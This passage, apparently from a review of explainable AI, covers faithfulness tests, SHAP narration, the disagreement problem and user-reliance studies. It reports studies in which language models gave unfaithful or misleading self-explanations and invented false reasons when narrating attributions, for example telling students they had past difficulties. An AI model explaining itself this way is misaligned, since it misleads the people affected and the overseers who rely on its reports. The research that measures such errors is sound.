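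Having a language model write its steps as a program, which a computer then runs, guarantees that the answer follows from those steps. The model can still translate the question incorrectly, and the method does not work for open-ended questions.

Researchers can test a self-explanation requested after the answer by asking for one that makes a checkable claim. Editing the explanation would prove nothing, because the answer came first. For example, they ask the model to change the input just enough to reverse its answer, then submit the changed input as a new question. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

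Prompts that improve how an explanation looks can make it less faithful to the model's behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), some prompts told the model to identify the words that served as evidence before changing them. The resulting explanations were closer to the original text and more like the ones people give, but they were less faithful. The study attributes this to the structure the prompts imposed.

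### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should also help people work out what the model would do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test of self-explanations. They object that cue tests become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less easily swayed. Their own test has four steps:

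1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model predicts the first model's answer for this patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers, and the researchers compare the two predictions with what it said.

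The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Part of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For one model with a gain of 35.6%, a perfect predictor would have reached 77.8%.

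Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

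Self-explanations might help only because any sensible explanation would. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They interpret the difference as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. That may be right, but most of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

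The predictors in this study were language models, not people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test that also included human participants, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were positive.

An explanation can also be true and still fail the test, because it leaves out what the reader needs to predict the next case. For example, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that her missed payment and high debt were together enough for a refusal, but a reader might wrongly predict from this that she would be approved without the debt.

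In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour to explain in ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 gave the range of a function that generates random numbers as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

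Karvonen and colleagues then had a stronger model predict which edits would change such behaviour. Access to three tools that read the target model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them.

### Training models to explain themselves

Anthropic's 2025 study found that training models to get correct answers made their reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Other researchers have trained for faithfulness directly, including Hase and Potts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). According to Karvonen and colleagues, their method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted cues but only 2 points in a more general test.

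Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. The researchers determined the correct answers by making the edits. Training made the models' predictions much better on new conversations and on planted cues, which had not been part of the training. The trained models roughly matched a stronger outside model that read the same conversations.

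These yes-or-no predictions have little practical use, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see the result. An explanation that named a cause the user had not thought of would be more useful, but training on full written explanations had mixed results. A large model's accuracy at recognising when a cue had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, while a small model did not improve. On ordinary conversations, the explanations written after training helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

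It is also unclear whether a trained model draws on information that only it can access. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. This result does not directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who studied free-form explanations by larger models. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model on explanations of its original behaviour, then checks whether its new explanations fit that behaviour or its behaviour after training. The paper reports that the explanations follow the changes in behaviour, which suggests that the model does more than repeat what it learned about its earlier self.

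### Narrating another model's attributions

A language model that puts SHAP results into words has an easier task, because SHAP has already supplied the reasons. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately five language models reported those reasons. They trained models to predict credit risk, staff turnover and students' results, and selected 400 people with unfavourable predictions. Each language model received the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims from each narrative so that the researchers could compare them with the original figures.

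| Narrator | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Most errors about direction were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini always presented it as a reason for the refusal, which is what most people would expect it to be. In 86% of all errors about direction, the narrator presented a point in the person's favour as a point against them.

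Narrators also invented reasons when the figures contained none. For a third of the students, all three main features pointed towards passing. Two narrators then told some students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties. GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

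These errors affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini treated one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage when it was an advantage. More women than men in the data had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding the employees' sex from the narrator would not solve this, because the error came from how it treated years of experience. The two most accurate narrators showed no such differences in faithfulness.

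Other differences arose because the narrator was given the group each person belonged to. For 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that race or other protected characteristics had played no part in the decision. This was true, but it used up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the narrator was given their race, and 28% when it was not.

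A narrative can also match the SHAP figures exactly and still mislead. When the reference point is someone with high debt only, the refused applicant's debt gets an attribution of 0. A narrator could accurately report that her debt contributed nothing, and she might conclude that there was no point in paying it off, although she can't get the loan unless she does.

Some systems adapt the narrative to its reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. One language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third checks it against the SHAP figures and can send it back. The checker rejected one narrative written for a patient because it listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a stroke prediction, although high blood pressure had lowered the predicted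 risk in that case.

The patient versions were simpler than those for clinicians and, by design, left out the patients' actual measurements. They also moved factors that patients can change, such as weight, up the list by an average of 0.6 places. This may help someone decide what to do, but it misstates which factors most influenced the model. When a language model compared the texts with the SHAP figures, the direction of effects agreed in 70% of cases for patients and 100% for clinicians. Some of the remaining 30% for patients may be omissions instead of errors.

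Five people without medical training rated the patient versions 4.2 out of 5 for understanding, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. They did not rate the SHAP output, so the survey can't show how much the narratives improved on it. *NEURON* (2026), which describes another clinical system, makes that comparison. Its narratives scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgment, against 0.56 for SHAP alone, and covered features that accounted for 94% of the total attribution.

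Checking for errors automatically is fairly simple because the correct figures are available. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends the necessary corrections to the narrator.

Accurate narratives may still not help anyone make better decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate non-expert readers on five tasks based on forecasts of a household's electricity use. Narratives did not improve accuracy on any of them. When estimating how far off a forecast was, the simulated readers were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative, a difference small enough to be chance. When the input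 was unlike anything in the training data, the narratives made the simulated readers less likely to notice that the forecast was unreliable.

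## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Software can check a narrator's sentences against the SHAP figures, but researchers usually have nothing to check the figures against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if researchers knew which features mattered to a model, they would not need to estimate feature importance. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by altering the input, the training data or the model and checking whether the explanation fits what happens.

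### Deleting the features that supposedly matter

A common test, called comprehensiveness, deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. A larger change counts as better. The sufficiency measure described at the start keeps only those features, so a smaller change counts as better.

Shanklin and colleagues find that measures of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This happens even in the loan model. Suppose one explanation of the refusal names the missed payment and high debt, and another names the missed payment and the short time in the job. Suppose also that deleting a mark means setting it to 0. The applicant's actual score is 20.

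| Marks named in the explanation | Score without these marks | Change | Score with only these marks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Missed payment, short time in job | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

Comprehensiveness favours the explanation that names her short time in the job, while sufficiency favours the one that names her debt.

The result also depends on the reference point. If deleting a mark means copying the value from someone whose only mark is high debt, deleting the applicant's debt has no effect. Keeping just the missed payment and the short time in the job then leaves her score at 20, and the explanation that names those two does better on both measures. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed depending on which values replaced the deleted features.

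Other measures compare the changes in the model's output that the attributions predict with the changes that actually occur. One of these, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the two. Which method looks more faithful depends on which deletions the tester tries. For the refused applicant, the gradient gave −10, −50 and −30, and the Shapley values were −10, −35 and −15. If the tester deletes one mark at a time, the gradient is exactly right, and the Shapley values are 15 points out for both the missed payment and the debt. If the tester deletes all three marks together, the Shapley values correctly predict a rise of 60 points, while the gradient predicts 90.

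The faithfulness estimate, one of five metrics in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), is more lenient. It measures how closely the attributions rise and fall with the changes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Shapley values score 0.94 on single deletions. Some researchers also test whether the attributions add up to the difference from the reference point, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to add up pass trivially.

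Images raise a further problem, because deleting pixels produces pictures unlike anything in the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A large drop after deletion may therefore show only that the network classifies unfamiliar pictures badly.

### Retraining after the deletion

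Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

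A network retrained on images with a random 90% of their pixels removed still reached 63.53% accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, so most of that drop came from the altered images being unlike the network's training data rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had deleted 75% of the features and started deleting the informative ones.

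They then applied the test to 18 versions of gradient methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, whose inventors had judged its maps by eye, also did no better than random. Two related methods, one averaging the squares of the noisy gradients and the other taking their variance, did far better than random.

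ROAR has its own weakness, because it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose all of the lender's past applicants had either both a missed payment and high debt or neither. If the engineers delete the missed payment from the records and retrain, the new model can use debt instead and be just as accurate. The missed payment would then seem not to have mattered, even though the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they delete different shares of the pixels and look for a sudden drop.

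The shape of the deleted area also affects a retrained network's accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased half of each image in a set of bird photographs without consulting any model. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle.

This suggested that blurry heat maps, which cause pixels to be deleted in clumps, would have an unfair advantage. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps with two simple filters. The filters had no access to the network, so they could not add information about it, but they improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons. They improved the score on ROAD, a later test designed to reduce such distortions, in 154. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to delete whole objects, so part of that success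 may also have come from the shape of the deletions.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the choice between testing a model on strange inputs and testing a substitute model by building the test into the model's design. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the attribution predicts the effects of changes to the input and training has prepared the model for those changes. This standard is sensible, but most existing models do not meet it because their developers did not train them for such changes.

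### Models with a known rule

Researchers can also train a model on synthetic data labelled by a known rule, then check whether the explanation identifies that rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this for simple images, time series and tables. It constructs reference explanations by intervening on the inputs, then measures how closely a method's distribution of importance matches them.

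A planted rule is a fair test only if the model has learned it. Ragodos and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME often got the direction of known effects wrong, and did worse as the number of features grew. But they were measuring agreement with the data, and an explanation that failed that test might still have described the model correctly. Testers can remove this doubt by writing the rule into the model itself, as in the loan formula.

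The right attributions depend on the reference point as well as the model, so even complete knowledge of the model does not determine them. Anyone who writes an answer key has to choose a reference point, and methods that use the same one will score better. Planted rules are more useful for catching clear mistakes, such as attributing a decision to a feature that the model never uses.

### Scrambling the model

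An explanation of what a network has learned should change if everything it learned is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of heat maps. The first replaced the weights of a network trained to recognise objects with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. The second compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained to memorise shuffled labels. The new network got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones.

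Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird in a photograph after several stages of scrambling the network, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the reference point, so the image remains visible even when the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps. The detector has no access to any network, but a person who saw the bird's edges highlighted might still take them for an explanation.

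Failing these tests is a serious problem for anyone who wants to debug a network, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't reveal a fault in them. But a method can pass and still be wrong, since one that assigned the correct attributions to the wrong features would also produce different results whenever the weights changed.

The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, and its maps highlighted the right object. A failure on one set of images may therefore be due as much to the images as to the method.

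### When methods disagree

No test settles which explanation is right, so people who use several methods have to decide what to do when the results conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They were concerned when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

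Krishna and colleagues defined six measures of agreement from these interviews. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = (number of shared features among the top k) / k

In the loan example, the two largest Shapley values belong to the missed payment and the debt if the reference applicant has no marks. If the reference applicant has high debt, they belong to the missed payment and the short time in the job. The two explanations share only the missed payment, so their agreement with k = 2 is ½, even though both come from the same method.

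Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk ratings from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank.
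- For photographs divided into large regions, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with 95% of their top regions in common.
- For single pixels in photographs, the rankings by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically none.

Some of this disagreement is expected. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, while the other two estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. These quantities can differ, so disagreement alone does not show that any of the methods is unfaithful.

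Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing them to another 25 participants, about half of them from universities. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had been published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. People who choose by intuition tend to favour the more plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

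Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that is just 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, and the resulting model might be simpler to explain. However, two methods can agree and both be wrong, so their explanations still need to be checked against the model's behaviour.

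### What an attribution cannot reveal

A mathematical result shows that even a perfectly calculated attribution can leave unclear whether increasing an input would raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. The reference applicant scores 50 and the applicant being explained scores 70, so her income gets an attribution of +20. In one such model, the score rises with income at her level. In another, the score peaks at a lower income and is falling at hers. The attribution is +20 in both, so she can't tell from it whether a raise would help or hurt her score.

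In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general. Suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature near a given case. Always guessing "rises" is right for 100% of rising models and 0% of falling ones, while flipping a coin is right 50% of the time for each, so both strategies' success rates add up to 100%. They prove that no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

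The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The method is complete (its attributions add up) and linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values, and at least part of the reference group lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
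- The model could be any member of a rich class, in which every kind of behaviour near the case can occur together with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The user knows nothing else about the model.

Under these conditions, a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

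The theorem does not make the attributions false. They still correctly divide the difference from the reference point according to the chosen rule. Nor does it apply to linear models, where the attributions do reveal the direction of each effect, or to plain gradients, which are reliable for very small changes. (The loan model falls outside it too, because its features are yes or no.)

A rule could fall short of a guarantee because it fails on a few contrived models, yet work on all the others, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In one simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost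 every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

These questions are often easy to answer without an attribution. The lender can run the model once with D set to 0 to find out whether the refused applicant would get the loan if she paid off her debt. For continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries a user needs to detect that a model is sensitive to a feature it ought to ignore. If the output can change no faster than the input, five queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature moves the output by more than 1%. Testing ten features at once, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries therefore work best for a specific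 question about a few features, and they require access to the model.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that whether post-hoc explanations are useful depends on the incentives of whoever provides them. An engineer debugging a model has every reason to look for the most revealing explanation, but a lender explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it does not.

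They start from the claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so many explanations are admissible and the party that provides the explanation can choose among them. That party chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and models that make nearly the same decisions can have different explanations. In one of their experiments, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions matched. In another, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a set of German credit records. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

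The lender can therefore give whichever admissible explanation is hardest to contest, and the applicant has no objective grounds to demand another. Explanations can also be manipulated.

Bordt and colleagues point out that an outside examiner needs to be able to query the model even to check that an explanation matches it. An examiner with that access would learn more by testing the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for different groups of people, and could ignore the lender's explanations. Access to the source code and training data would expose outright manipulation, but would not show which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

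This is a strong argument against relying on explanations chosen by the lender to uncover discrimination, but a weaker one for giving applicants no explanation, because they usually can't query the model and have no better source of information. A duty to tell the truth also limits what the lender can say. It could not, for example, tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan but for her short time in the job. A regulator could narrow the choice further by prescribing the method and the reference group. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any particular settings are uniquely reasonable, but a convention can limit the lender's discretion even if other conventions would also be reasonable. The lender could still choose among equally accurate models.

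### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that explaining black boxes is a mistake where decisions can seriously harm people. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. One that matches only 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones. Rudin would rather call most post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions".

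Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not. Nobody outside the company could check, because the formula was secret.

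COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of them, most defendants' forms will contain at least one error. The score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, which a judge might not realise. A readable model would make both problems easier to spot.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

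These examples come from Rudin's own field, but Krishna and colleagues' study of disagreement provides a separate comparison. They trained four kinds of model on two of their datasets. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, is the easiest of the four to read.

| Model | Predicting COMPAS risk ratings | German credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
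| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The simplest model matched the best on one dataset and was a point behind on the other. The German test set contained only 200 people, so differences of a few points there mean little. The table supports Rudin for small sets of records like these, but it can't show what would happen with thousands of features or millions of borrowers.

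Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this requirement would rarely, if ever, allow a black box. Part of the reason is that a company would have to prove that no such readable model exists, and failing to find one is not proof. Rudin acknowledges that companies also have a financial motive to resist the requirement, because customers would not pay for each prediction if they could apply a three-rule model themselves.

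Critics of the proposal can point to images and text, where neural networks have a large advantage. Rudin replies that even there, designers can build in some readability without losing accuracy. The patch-by-patch X-ray classifier supports her claim, since it nearly matched a standard network, but it shows only how much each patch contributed, not what the network recognised in it. Bordt and colleagues think much of their criticism would not apply to readable models, but warn that requiring such models could hold back innovation. They also knew of no research on how readable models perform when the parties have opposing interests.

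Even a readable model can have several correct explanations for one decision, as the loan formula does. But if the lender publishes the formula, the applicant can calculate what she needs to change instead of depending on the lender's choice of explanation.

Publishing a language model's weights would not help people in this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tries to extend Rudin's approach by training language models whose attributions are faithful by design. These models are less readable than a three-rule model, because a user could trust the attributions to show which parts of the input mattered but could not follow the whole computation.

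## What people want from explanations and what they do with them

If the lender published its formula, the refused applicant would have an explanation that matched the model perfectly, but whether it helped her would depend on what she wanted to know and what she concluded from it. Researchers have used surveys and interviews to study what people want explained, and experiments to study what they do with explanations. In many of the experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow a model's advice but did little to help them notice when the advice was wrong.

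### What people ask for

Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people about the generative AI tools they used. Of the 250 end-users, 28% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the 94 builders and 49% of the 56 policymakers. In all three groups, the two most common priorities were being able to trust that the output is accurate and keeping their personal data private. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how the system works.

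The participants also rated the importance of 13 features, such as plain-language explanations and source citations, and said whether the tool they used offered them. On a scale of 0 to 100, importance exceeded reported availability by an average of 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. The gap among end-users was 55 points for an indication of how confident the system is in its answer. Some features may exist where end-users don't look. Only 29% of end-users, compared with 73% of builders, knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limits.

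These answers concern tools that people choose to use, and people whom a system has rejected may want something else. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (Olckers, Vidler and Walsh, 2022) surveyed people who had recently applied for jobs through an Australian website. The questions covered rejections in general, not only those involving AI. When asked an open question about what an explanation should contain, 53% wanted to know why they had been unsuccessful, 27% wanted to know how to improve, and only 12% asked about the other applicants.

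The respondents then chose one item from a list. The largest share, 39%, chose how their profile would need to change, while 26% chose the main factors the employer had used to distinguish between applicants and 24% chose the characteristics of the successful applicants. Reasons had been the most common request in the open answers, but the list had no item for why the employer had rejected that particular person. Olckers and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could show applicants how their profile would need to change, and that measures of feature importance could show them the main factors.

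Thirteen people asked specifically for the truth, for honesty or for the real reason, in effect requesting a faithful explanation instead of a plausible one. However, only 141 of the nearly 13,000 people invited completed the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. More information can also hurt people. Olckers and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rejected applicants who learned how their test scores compared with those of successful candidates considered the process fairer but thought less of themselves.

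People who work for lenders have different priorities. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, most of them in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using a system. Ease of understanding mattered because it determined whether colleagues would adopt the system and could defend its decisions.

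SHAP was not always easy to understand. One interviewee had shown SHAP plots for a credit-scoring model to a bank's business staff, who were used to regression coefficients and could not interpret the plots. The interviewee had to sort the effects by hand into simple categories, such as linear, inverse or more complex. Another interviewee used language models to make Shapley values easier to understand, which risks the narration errors described earlier.

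An explanation also fails if its reader does not know what its features mean. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone for low "income" and low "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. The paper presents a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand a feature, tested on 1,440 people with nine features from lending, hiring and medicine.

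The answers reflected two separate judgments: whether people knew what a feature meant and how it was measured, and whether they thought it made sense to use it for the prediction. For numerical features, the correlation between the two was only about 0.5, so people can understand a feature and still object to its use. Rossberg and colleagues propose that developers use such scores to choose features before training a model. The scores measure how much people believe they understand, which may be more than they actually do.

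### When people can see the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. The researchers varied whether the model had two features or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

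In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged 12 apartments. Those who were shown a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. As the researchers expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box.

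But their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than the black-box group's were. Staying closer would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people using it. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a $50,000 difference between the two groups.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. All four groups that used the model gave higher estimates for this apartment than people who had no model. Those who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its bad prediction than those who could not (p = 0.003).

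A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave very similar results. In both, the people who saw all eight coefficients had the most trouble predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since someone busy with eight coefficients may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms.

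The participants saw the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation cannot account for these results. The results qualify Rudin's argument for readable models. An expert with time to study such a model may well find its faults before anyone uses it, but a person who consults it on case after case may still miss one it gets wrong.

### Following advice because it comes with reasons

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Supporters hope explanations will reduce both errors, because a user who sees a bad reason should suspect that the advice is bad too.

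Early studies seemed to confirm this, because people made better decisions with explained advice than on their own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) noted that in almost all of these studies, the model alone would have done better still. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone reached 87.0%. The participants could have done better by agreeing with the model every time, so their improvement did not show that they could tell good advice from bad.

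Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model and the average participant were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. In every condition, people with a model's help were more accurate than people alone or the model alone. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only how confident the model was. They often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

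The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with advice from a model, and the advice is correct for 80 of them.

| | Officer right when the model is right (80 cases) | Officer right when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Advice with explanations | 76 | 6 | 82 |

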